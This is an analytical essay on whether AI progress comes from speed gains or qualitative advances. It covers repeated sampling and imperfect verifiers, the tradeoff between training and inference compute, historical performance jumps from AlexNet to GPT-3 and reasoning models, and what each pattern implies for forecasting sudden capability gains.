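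Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested the mechanism more directly. They invented problems in four unusual algebraic systems, trained models only on single operations, and tested them on problems with two to five operations. Success on the longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. In their illustration, raising the success rate per step from 30% to 70% raises success on a five-step problem from 0.24% to 17%.

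### Thousands of tries at the same problem

Brown and colleagues ran language models up to 10,000 times per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs in one try and 56% within 250 tries. The best system at the time fixed 43% in one try.

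The weaker model could also be cheaper. With the same supporting software, five tries per bug with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 for the whole collection and fixed 29.6% of the bugs, while one try per bug with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and fixed 26.7%.

Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of tries and found that models from the same family gave curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. So on a given task, using a better model in the family had roughly the same effect as multiplying the number of tries by a constant, just as lowering the coefficient on a scaling curve has the same effect as multiplying training compute by a constant.

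In one case, extra runs did not help at all. The Pythia models, an older open family, solved none of the problems in a competitive programming set, even with 10,000 tries at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of the same problems with one try and 7.1% with 10,000.

Repeated runs can also produce a correct answer that selection methods fail to pick out. On the MATH collection of word problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave at least one correct answer to 82.9% of problems with 100 tries and 98.4% with 10,000. When Brown and colleagues chose the final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the same increase in tries raised the best result only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

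### Checks that make mistakes

Programs can have hidden bugs even if they pass their tests. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived a formula for how much such mistakes matter. Let p be the probability that a try is correct, t the probability that the check accepts a correct result, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Each try then gives a correct and accepted result with probability a = tp, and an accepted result of either kind with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the user picks at random among the accepted results, the probability of ending up with a correct one after N tries is

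S(N) = (a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, this approaches a/s, the share of accepted results that are correct. More tries raise the chance that some result passes the check, but not the chance that a passing result is correct.

In the 100-step example, suppose the check accepts every correct result and 1% of wrong ones. The weaker system's success rate can never exceed 37%, the same as the better system achieves in a single run with no check. With the same check, the better system can reach 98%. The check's mistakes hurt the weaker system more because nearly all its results are wrong, so the 1% of wrong results that the check accepts outnumber the correct ones.

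Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same limit in real programs. They took programs that passed a benchmark's basic tests and ran a much larger set of hidden tests on them. For some of the weaker models, the programs that passed the basic tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of tries could have closed the gap. When they added a penalty for each faulty program that passed the basic tests, the best number of tries was often below ten.

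A stronger model also needs a stricter check, because its mistakes are harder to spot. Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the basic tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. The GPT-4o programs that passed were still more likely to be correct, because GPT-4o wrote far fewer wrong ones.

### Errors that repeat

The formula 1/p for the average number of runs needed to solve a problem assumes that every problem is equally hard. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If that were its success rate on every problem, ten tries would solve 96% of them. Iyengar calculated only 61% from the rates on individual problems, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. The extra tries mostly go to problems that it either solves quickly or hardly ever solves.

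Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the benefit of using a different model for some of the tries. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80. In another benchmark, all 175 systems that developers had submitted failed to fix the same 26 of 500 software bugs.

AI judges share mistakes too. In a test with eight judges, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of them. Checking each answer nine times instead of once therefore brought no useful gain on those problems. On graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and with 64 candidate answers the extra checking raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points.

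### Trading training compute for inference compute

The best-known measurement of the tradeoff between training and search comes from Hex, a board game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself. A network suggests promising moves and a search looks ahead from them, so either more training or more search can improve play.

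On a nine-by-nine board, each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a fifteenfold increase in search at the same playing strength. At this rate, increasing the search from 1 position to 512, the full range tested, was worth about a 200-fold increase in training compute. For a given network, though, the benefit of more search eventually levelled off.

Jones found that playing strength in Hex rose smoothly with compute. He had wondered whether it would jump at some level of compute, as it might if a network suddenly discovered a key idea. He cautioned that the smooth rise might be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules.

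Whether extra training or extra runs would take less compute depends on how often people use the model. A language model with ten billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train and 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 10,000-token answer. If the rate from Hex applied, training it on ten times as much text would take another 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP and save 14 of every 15 runs. The savings would equal the extra training compute after about 190 million answers. Someone who wants only a few very good answers would use less compute by running the existing model more times.

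### What reasoning models changed

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Earlier language models could write out intermediate steps, but doing so at great length did little to improve their answers. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A single response from one of these models often includes an attempt, a note that it contains a mistake, and a new attempt.

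Noticing mistakes is valuable in a long task. If a system with a 5% error rate per step catches and corrects half of its errors, its success rate on the 100-step task rises from 0.6% to 8%. If it catches and corrects four errors in five, its success rate rises to 37%, the same as the better system's.

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025) estimated the compute-equivalent gain of reasoning models over non-reasoning models. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of earlier GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the compute of the model they took as the reasoning model's starting point. The gain of o1 over GPT-4o was about 9 times on graduate-level science questions. Across several models and benchmarks, their central estimate was about 10 times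 (seven months of progress at 50-fold growth a year), with a range of 1 to 100 times.

They also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. The gain came about equally from the new training and the longer thinking, so each was worth roughly a factor of three. Extended thinking used 10 to 20 times as many tokens, which is a worse trade-off than in Hex, where 15 times as much search was worth 10 times as much training.

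These figures are rough because Ho and Berg had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from, and their curve did not account for other improvements in training. They also note that a very large equivalent may be purely hypothetical, because there is not enough text for a training run of that size. They found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined, including one on identifying where a photograph was taken.

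### Whether the older models could have matched them

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reasoning training. The trained versions did much better in one try, but with tens or hundreds of tries, the original models caught up and then solved more problems. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 tries.

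Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems. They concluded that reasoning training had made good solutions more frequent without creating new kinds of reasoning. By that account, the training produced a speed gain, but users of the original model could match it with extra tries only if they could recognise the correct answer.

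Later studies found gains as well as losses. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that after a standard form of reasoning training, the model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems it could solve before, and newly solved 5.4%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the original model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable during training.

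This is puzzling at first because reinforcement learning strengthens only what already works. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, a problem with no successful attempts gives the model no correct solution to learn from. The experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that training on easier problems makes individual steps more reliable, so the model can then complete longer problems on which it never received a reward.

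Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, because a model that fails 128 times in a row is in practice unable to do the task. But the improvement in their own example can also be described as a speed gain of about 70-fold, since raising the success rate from 0.24% to 17% cuts the average number of tries needed from about 410 to about 6. Failing 256 times in a row shows only that the success rate is probably below about 1.2%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many tries to allow before calling a problem impossible.

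The open models in these experiments are small by current standards. The best comparison of recent commercial models comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations each of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, released between May 2025 and March 2026. All the models had the same budgets, from 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, and could submit many answers.

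With equal budgets, the newer models solved more tasks and did so more consistently. Their savings in tokens were smaller and less regular. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, the two oldest models stopped improving at lower budgets than the later ones generally did. This is evidence that older models cannot match newer ones just by using more inference compute, but the test included only 12 of the problems, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

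Repeated errors seem to be a large part of the explanation. In one version of the test, the program reported after each submission whether the answer was right. Even so, 86% of the failed attempts on FrontierMath and 99% of those on a software benchmark ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. Few attempts ran out of tokens, and raising the limit on the software benchmark from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points on average.

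Results on longer software tasks support the same conclusion. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, asks a model to rebuild an entire program without seeing the original code. Models get large budgets to do this. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes the benchmark's developers as saying that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar tool.

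All six models in the main comparison by McFadyen and colleagues were already reasoning models. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of GPT-4 or its contemporaries with 2026 budgets. With tens or hundreds of tries, those older models could probably have matched the first reasoning models on many short problems whose answers can be reliably checked. On tasks that take hours of connected work, even models only a year old level off below their successors, so still older ones are unlikely to have caught up on any realistic budget.

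### Which tasks allow the exchange

Formal mathematics is the best case for replacing quality with extra runs. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a user can discard any number of failures at no risk. The weaker model still needs a realistic chance of finding the whole proof, or parts that the checker can verify separately. Programming is the next best case, to the extent that the tests cover everything the program has to do.

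Short questions gain more from separate attempts than long projects do. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same number of tokens, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many subjects, splitting the tokens raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the score rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Ten attempts did better than one there only when the total budget was close to the maximum of ten million tokens, or about a million per attempt.

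Many runs of a weaker system are a poor substitute for a better one when judging a result is about as hard as producing it. A weaker system can write a hundred business strategies or research proposals, but someone still has to recognise the best one, and a judge with the same blind spots as the writer won't help much. Repeated attempts don't help at all if the first one changes the situation, unless they can be made beforehand in a realistic simulation. A negotiator whose opening offer offends the other side cannot go back and try a different one.

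## Past jumps in AI performance and what caused them

Historical records show how often performance has jumped, and sometimes whether the cause was a new method, faster computers or a larger budget. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, measures the size of a jump in years of progress. Its researchers extend the earlier trend to the date of a new result, then divide the result's distance above that line by the yearly rate of progress.

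When jumps are measured in years of previous progress, the first entry in any record is left out. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of the number of Xootr scooters in the world, which presumably went from zero to one on the first day of production. That counts as infinitely many years of progress by this method, but the change hardly matters.

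### Jumps in other technologies

In a collection last updated in 2021, AI Impacts (2015) lists ten events that each caused a robust jump in at least one measure, equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. It also lists 53 events that caused smaller or less robust jumps. A jump is robust if it survives slight changes in how one extends the earlier trend. Of the 38 measures AI Impacts checked, 20 contained at least one jump of more than ten years, and 12 contained a robust jump of more than a century. Because it looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, AI Impacts suggests using these shares only as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

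| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| A new superconducting material, 1987 | Highest temperature at which any material superconducts | 140 |
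| Eli Whitney's cotton gin, 1793 | Cotton ginned per person per day | 10 to 25 |
| Penicillin, 1940s | US deaths from syphilis | no jump above 10 |

Nuclear weapons were a huge advance in energy per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear advance in explosive power per dollar. Jumps were generally more common in narrow measures. Of 16 measures of a single product feature, 13 contained a jump, and 11 contained one equal to more than a century of progress. Of six broader measures of a product's performance, two contained a jump, and neither had one that large. The groups are small, but the difference fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother in whatever people are mainly trying to improve.

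Some events also changed the pace of later progress. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 material and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. An observer who sees only the first year or two of data can easily confuse a jump with a faster trend.

### Image recognition and chess

AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet competition persuaded much of the field to adopt deep learning. The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet reduced it to 16.4%. At the earlier pace of 2.4 percentage points a year, that drop would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. Assuming instead that the error rate falls by a constant percentage each year, it was about four years ahead. AI Impacts also found no jump of more than ten years, although the trend before AlexNet rests on only two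 years of results.

Convolutional networks were more than twenty years old, but AlexNet was far larger than the early ones and used graphics processors to learn from over a million images. Newer techniques also helped. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment in which Karpathy added modern techniques to a 1989 convolutional network and cut its error rate by more than half with no extra data or compute.

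Chess has a much longer record, as the Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated programs since 1984. It uses the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means scoring about three points in every four games. AI Impacts found no jump in these ratings worth more than ten years of progress up to 2018. A smaller jump in 2007 was worth a little over five years. At about that time, a strong new program, Rybka, took the lead, and the association moved its tests of the best programs from single-core computers to much faster quad-core ones. The jump therefore probably came from both a better method and more computing power.

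Hardware seems to have mattered more than software over the whole history of computer chess. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Adamczewski (2022) studied how chess programs improved at a fixed processor speed and found that hardware explained about twice as much of the progress as software did.

The balance between hardware and algorithmic gains differs in other fields. Koch and colleagues (2022) ran new optimization programs on old computers and old programs on new ones. Hardware had become about 20 times as fast, while the algorithms had improved by a factor of about 9 for one class of problems and about 50 for a harder class. Sherry and Thompson (2021) surveyed many kinds of algorithms and found that around half had improved little or not at all, so progress on a particular kind of algorithm can differ greatly from the average rate of software progress.

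The Swedish ratings also leave out Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaZero, because the association tests only programs that people can run on ordinary computers. When Christiano asked Yudkowsky in 2021 what he expected the chess graph to look like, Yudkowsky guessed that it would rise faster when each of these systems appeared. A record of the strongest system on any hardware might support him better than the association's list does.

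### Go

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. Yudkowsky cites it as a break in the trend, and Christiano tried to measure the break during their debate. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, where a stone is roughly the gap between neighbouring amateur ranks. The best programs of 2012 played like strong amateurs. The first version of AlphaGo that DeepMind described, about four years later, was four or five stones stronger than those programs, and one of those stones came from using more compute during play. By this measure, that version was close to the trend.

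Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, made a larger jump in 2017, gaining about eight more handicap stones in strength. Christiano first estimated that it came five or six years ahead of schedule. Yudkowsky objected that Elo was the obvious measure and that someone could have chosen stones in hindsight because they made the history look smooth. Christiano then redid the calculation in Elo. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs, and the earlier rate was about 200 points a year, so Go programs had made 16 years of progress in five, and AlphaGo Zero was 11 years early.

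At least two of those years came from using more hardware during play. DeepMind also rated programs through games among versions of the same system, which tends to exaggerate the gaps at the top. Christiano's best guess was about ten years, which he accepted was much more than five. This is the largest of the AI jumps considered here, and measuring it in Elo instead of stones nearly doubled its size.

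Christiano thought AlphaGo's jump happened because hardly anyone had invested in Go programs, and DeepMind put far more engineering into its prototype than anyone had put into an earlier attempt. Branwen objected to extrapolating from ratings because the previous method, which chose moves by playing out many random games, was no longer improving much. As of 2021, no program that relied on that method alone came near the human champions, so more money for it would probably not have produced AlphaGo.

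Both explanations seem to be needed. DeepMind's main addition was neural networks that judged positions and suggested moves. Similar networks had been winning image competitions since 2012, so the idea had been available for several years, but nobody had paid to develop it fully for Go. The result was a quality gain over the old method on any realistic budget, but it was so large and sudden because a rich company had entered a field with few competitors.

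AlphaZero, a later version of AlphaGo, learned Go, chess and shogi with a single method. Some people regard that as a jump in the ability of one system to play many games. AI Impacts had not investigated the claim, and questioned whether anyone had put much effort into that goal before. If nobody had, there would be no earlier trend to measure a jump against.

### GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2 in early 2019 and 17 billion for Turing-NLG, a Microsoft model from February 2020. GPT-3's design was nearly the same as GPT-2's, and Christiano estimated that spending increased about a hundredfold.

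One participant in the 2021 discussion plotted the record scores on Penn Treebank, a small text collection that researchers had for years used to compare language models. GPT-3 was visibly ahead of the trend, but at the usual rate of progress, other models would have matched its score in another year or two.

A calculation based on compute gives a similar answer. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 takes 2.9 years. GPT-3 came about 15 months after GPT-2, so it was roughly 1.6 years early. But OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the compute in the largest runs was doubling every 3.4 months, which is more than elevenfold a year. At that rate, GPT-3 was only about seven months early. Another participant doubted that it was a jump in spending at all.

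GPT-3 is the clearest case of a jump that came from a bigger budget rather than a new method. Four months earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had published the scaling curve relating a language model's loss to its training compute. Anyone who knew the curve and OpenAI's planned spending could have predicted GPT-3's loss quite well.

Branwen replied that nobody cared about the loss. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and no one had predicted from the loss curve at what loss this ability would appear, or which ability would come next. Another participant answered that loss and ability are often closely related. In a Google chatbot study, people's ratings of how sensible and specific the replies were rose almost linearly as the chatbot's prediction error fell.

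Christiano agreed that people were right to be surprised by GPT-3. He thought they were surprised because the trend had continued when many sceptics had expected, without good reason, that it would fail. That explains why the loss fell as it did, but not when particular abilities appear, which was Branwen's question.

### Training budgets and unspent money

In 2019, plenty of unspent money was available for a jump like GPT-3. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and that July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. If OpenAI could have spent all of it on a single run at the same prices, the run would have had about 23,000 times as much compute as GPT-2 used, equal to more than six years of growth at fivefold a year.

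A few years later, a participant in a related online discussion imagined that the US government had been running a secret AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project for five years. It would have cost around $1 trillion, 10,000 times what the participant took as the cost of the largest known projects, $100 million. At the growth rate OpenAI had reported, that difference would equal slightly under four years of progress. At fivefold growth a year, it would equal 5.7 years.

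By late 2026, ordinary companies were planning to spend sums of that size. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That money covers several years and pays for serving customers as well as training, but no buyer is likely to appear with a thousand times as much money as the leading companies, as was possible in 2019. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so the remaining room for spending to grow is shrinking quickly.

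AI companies use much of their computing to run finished models and try out ideas, and they could still move it to a single training run. If a company's largest run uses 5% of its computing, suddenly using all of it would make the run 20 times as large, which equals 1.9 years of growth at fivefold a year. This would leave the company's customers without service, so a realistic jump would be smaller.

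This reserve will shrink if present trends continue. According to Epoch AI, total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year while capacity grows 2.6-fold, their share of capacity nearly doubles each year. Starting from 5%, it would reach 100% in less than five years, so training runs would have to start growing more slowly before then.

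AI Impacts makes a more general argument against sudden gains from hardware. If adding hardware brings unusually large improvements, developers have a strong incentive to buy it early, and should already be using a lot of it by the time AI approaches human ability. A jump would require the opportunity for such large gains to appear suddenly, for example because of a new algorithm.

### Why better efficiency has raised spending

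The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute that comparable models needed. After it released V3 and R1, many people predicted that more efficient methods would again leave money unspent, because laboratories would buy fewer processors.

Epoch AI argued the opposite, for two reasons. A better method makes a large training run more worthwhile, because the same budget now buys a more capable model. It also makes AI services cheaper, so customers buy more of them, especially if AI can do work they would otherwise pay people to do. The second reason holds only if customers buy enough more to offset the lower price. If the price halves and customers buy three times as much, total spending rises by half, but if they buy only 1.5 times as much, it falls by a quarter.

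The record so far supports Epoch AI. Spending on AI computing rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were also improving quickly. Those figures rule out the idea that efficiency always reduces spending, but they do not alone prove that efficiency caused the increase, since larger models were also becoming more useful for other reasons.

The history of computers shows how the pattern could end. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that the cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. US spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of the economy in 2000, then fell as a share once most buyers had what they needed. Epoch AI thinks AI might escape this limit by replacing labour. Wages make up about 60% of the US economy and computing hardware about 0.6%, so spending on hardware could in principle rise a hundredfold.

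Companies tend to spend more on compute when they have a better method, so the effects of the method and the spending are hard to separate in past jumps. If a method is three times as efficient and leads a company to spend four times as much on compute, the resulting model has 12 times the effective compute.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023

The most useful recent record is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI sets the scale's arbitrary units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. As Globaia points out, a score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another model's.

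Epoch AI drew one trend line through the record-setting models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another through the record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 onwards. The first line rises by about 6 points a year and the second by 14. In September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the second line was already 4.7 points above the first, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace.

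The jump alone was not conclusive, because the best of the first reasoning models, o1-mini, scored 136.6, which was within the older trend's range of about 127 to 138 for that date. The faster pace afterwards had a much larger effect. If the older trend had continued, the best score in November 2026 would have been around 146. The actual record was 174, more than four years ahead of that trend.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast in three of the four measures it tested. The three were the index, a combined score on mathematics tests, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts at each problem and no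 outside tools, a setup developers have not trained for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change.

The cause is hard to isolate because developers made three changes within a few months: they began training models to reason, spent more compute on reinforcement learning and let models write much longer answers. The first is a new method, while the other two are partly a matter of using more compute. The date of the acceleration is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI placed it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, so if that date is right, reasoning models can't have started it.

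Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), five points above the previous high, GPT-6 Astra's 169. That is a large step by recent standards, because no record between January 2025 and June 2026 beat the one before it by more than about 3 points. But at a rate of 14 points a year, five points is only about four months of progress.

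Fable 5.2 reached its score about five months earlier than the trend line predicted. Epoch AI's line, fitted to models released up to June, predicted 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1. The new score was just inside the top of that range. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it within days, so a method known only to Anthropic is unlikely to explain the whole jump.

### How the choice of measure creates or hides a jump

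Even these small differences depend partly on when the scores were calculated, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models and tests, which can move old scores by a few points. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gave 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. By late October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave 166 for Fable 5.1, and the later figure for GPT-6 Astra was 169. Changes of 2 or 3 points are about half of Fable 5.2's lead over the previous record. Comparing a new score with a trend line from an older version of the index can therefore make a model look months further ahead of the trend than it was.

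Whether a new model looks like a step forward also depends on which part of the index is used. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

A test with a narrow range of difficulty can make steady progress look sudden. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling to win the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. The index usually rises by about 7 points in that time.

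Very demanding tests can hide gradual progress. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. A pass-or-fail record would show no progress until the first model passed.

Whether progress looks like a sudden jump depends as much on the assumed shape of the trend as on the measure. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if one assumes that ship size grows by a constant percentage each year. AI Impacts found that a curve with an increasing growth rate fits earlier warships as well, and makes the ship only 11 or 13 years early. Similarly, a forecaster who drew a single accelerating curve through the AI index from 2023 to 2026 could describe reasoning models as part of the trend, while someone who had extended the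 straight line from 2023 would see a break.

### Models that companies have not released

In the public record, the date of each advance is its release date, which may be months after a company achieved it. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use.

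Delaying releases makes publicly visible progress more jumpy. Suppose a company's best internal model improves steadily by 14 points a year. If the company releases a new version every two months, the public sees steps of about 2.3 points. If it releases nothing for nine months and then releases its latest model, the public sees a single step of 10.5 points. Other companies may release models of similar strength in the meantime, so competition limits this effect unless all the leading companies hold back at once.

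Anthropic mentioned an internal model that scored 186.3 on the AECI measure, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, according to *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026). AECI scores are not comparable with those on Epoch AI's index. Lifland noted that the difference was about the same as that between two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and a reader replied that this was on trend. If so, Anthropic's internal progress was fast but steady, and a long delay before release would make it look like a jump on public graphs.

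Delayed releases can also hide a real jump. A company that made a sudden internal advance might release weaker versions first and the full model later, so public scores would rise gradually. Dating each model by when its training finished would correct both errors, but companies rarely publish those dates.

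## What each answer implies for forecasts of sudden gains

The size of a sudden gain in AI capability, and the warning that comes before it, depend on where most progress comes from. Real progress is a mixture, but the differences are easier to see in four simplified worlds, each with one source of progress: constant speed gains, gains that grow with scale, better data, or rare replacements of the whole approach.

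Suppose a laboratory uses 10^22 FLOP to train a model in a new way, and finds that the old way would have needed three times as much compute to match it. The largest training runs use about 10^26 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as this experiment. The result has different implications for those runs in each world.

### If most gains are constant speed gains

Here the new method also cuts the compute needed by a factor of three at 10^26 FLOP. If effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, this saving equals a little over three months of progress. A forecaster can extrapolate effective compute and expect each new method to move the field a short way along the trend line. A two-year jump would require a factor of 2,500, so between seven and eight threefold gains would have to arrive at once.

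Progress sometimes jumps ahead by a few months. *Over eight months of progress in two* compares two Anthropic models on the company's graph of the capabilities index. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scored about 8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, from February. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months, so the newer model arrived roughly four months earlier than the previous pace would suggest. These figures are approximate because the post's author read the scores off the graph by eye.

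Forecasters get good warning in this world. A cheap test measures the gain accurately, and anyone willing to spend three times as much could already have built the same model with the old method. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute would need a tenfold gain to catch up, so a threefold gain can only move a company ahead of everyone else if it is already near the frontier.

### If gains grow with scale

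Now suppose the saving doubles every time the compute spent on the new method grows tenfold. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows slightly faster than this on the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted. The table converts both kinds of gain into months of growth in effective compute, at a rate of fiftyfold a year.

| Compute spent on the new method (FLOP) | Constant gain | Gain that doubles with each tenfold increase in compute |
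|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 3 (3 months) | 3 (3 months) |
| 10^24 | 3 (3 months) | 12 (8 months) |
| 10^26 | 3 (3 months) | 48 (12 months) |
| 10^28 | 3 (3 months) | 192 (16 months) |

Two laboratories could get the same test result at 10^22 FLOP even if one had a three-month gain at the frontier and the other had a one-year gain. A forecaster needs results at several sizes to tell them apart, and even then the forecast is imprecise. If the gain grows by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4 with each tenfold increase in compute, it will be between 20 and 100 at 10^26 FLOP, or 9 to 14 months.

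The forecaster should also extrapolate efficiency against compute instead of against time. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, compared efficiency gains under growing and fixed compute, using an earlier version of the figures from Gundlach and colleagues. With compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, efficiency improved 21,400-fold and doubled about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, it improved 155-fold and doubled about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, so a forecaster who left it out would find much slower progress at fixed compute.

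Scale-dependent gains therefore make progress easier to predict in one way, since it slows if training runs stop growing. They also allow surprises, because a good method can look bad in small tests. If a method's relative efficiency doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, it can be half as efficient as the old method at 10^20 FLOP and 32 times as efficient at 10^26, which equals 11 months of progress.

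Some important methods probably went through such a stage. Ho suggests in Epoch AI's newsletter that training on human feedback and training models to reason would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, although both matter a great deal for recent models. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, and a weak model may produce none. Small tests can also make a change look better than it is. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that looked good in small runs and failed in large ones.

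In this scenario, the companies with the largest training budgets are the most likely to make a jump. A university group might discover the method and measure its slope, but it could not train the model that shows the full gain.

This also affects forecasts of what a legal limit on training runs would achieve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, developers limited to 10^24 FLOP will be able to match what now takes 10^26 after about four years. If most of that fall came from growing training runs, the limit would keep that capability out of reach for longer. Forethought adds that slowing algorithmic research while training runs keep growing would be harder than it seems, since better methods become more obvious as runs get larger.

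### If gains come mainly from data

A threefold gain from better training data is a geometric average over many skills. It could consist of an 81-fold gain on a quarter of the tasks and no gain on the rest, since the fourth root of 81 is 3. An 81-fold gain equals more than 13 months of progress on that quarter. Only people who used the model for those tasks would see a jump.

A forecaster should therefore extrapolate each skill separately and watch which training data companies buy. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) mentions reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. Such purchases are a sign of which skill will improve next, months before a model has it. Spending on data is also growing. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) puts the training-data industry at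 $10 billion and suggests it could reach $100 billion within a few years. AI agents now help produce practice tasks, so the supply of tasks may grow faster than the number of experts companies can hire.

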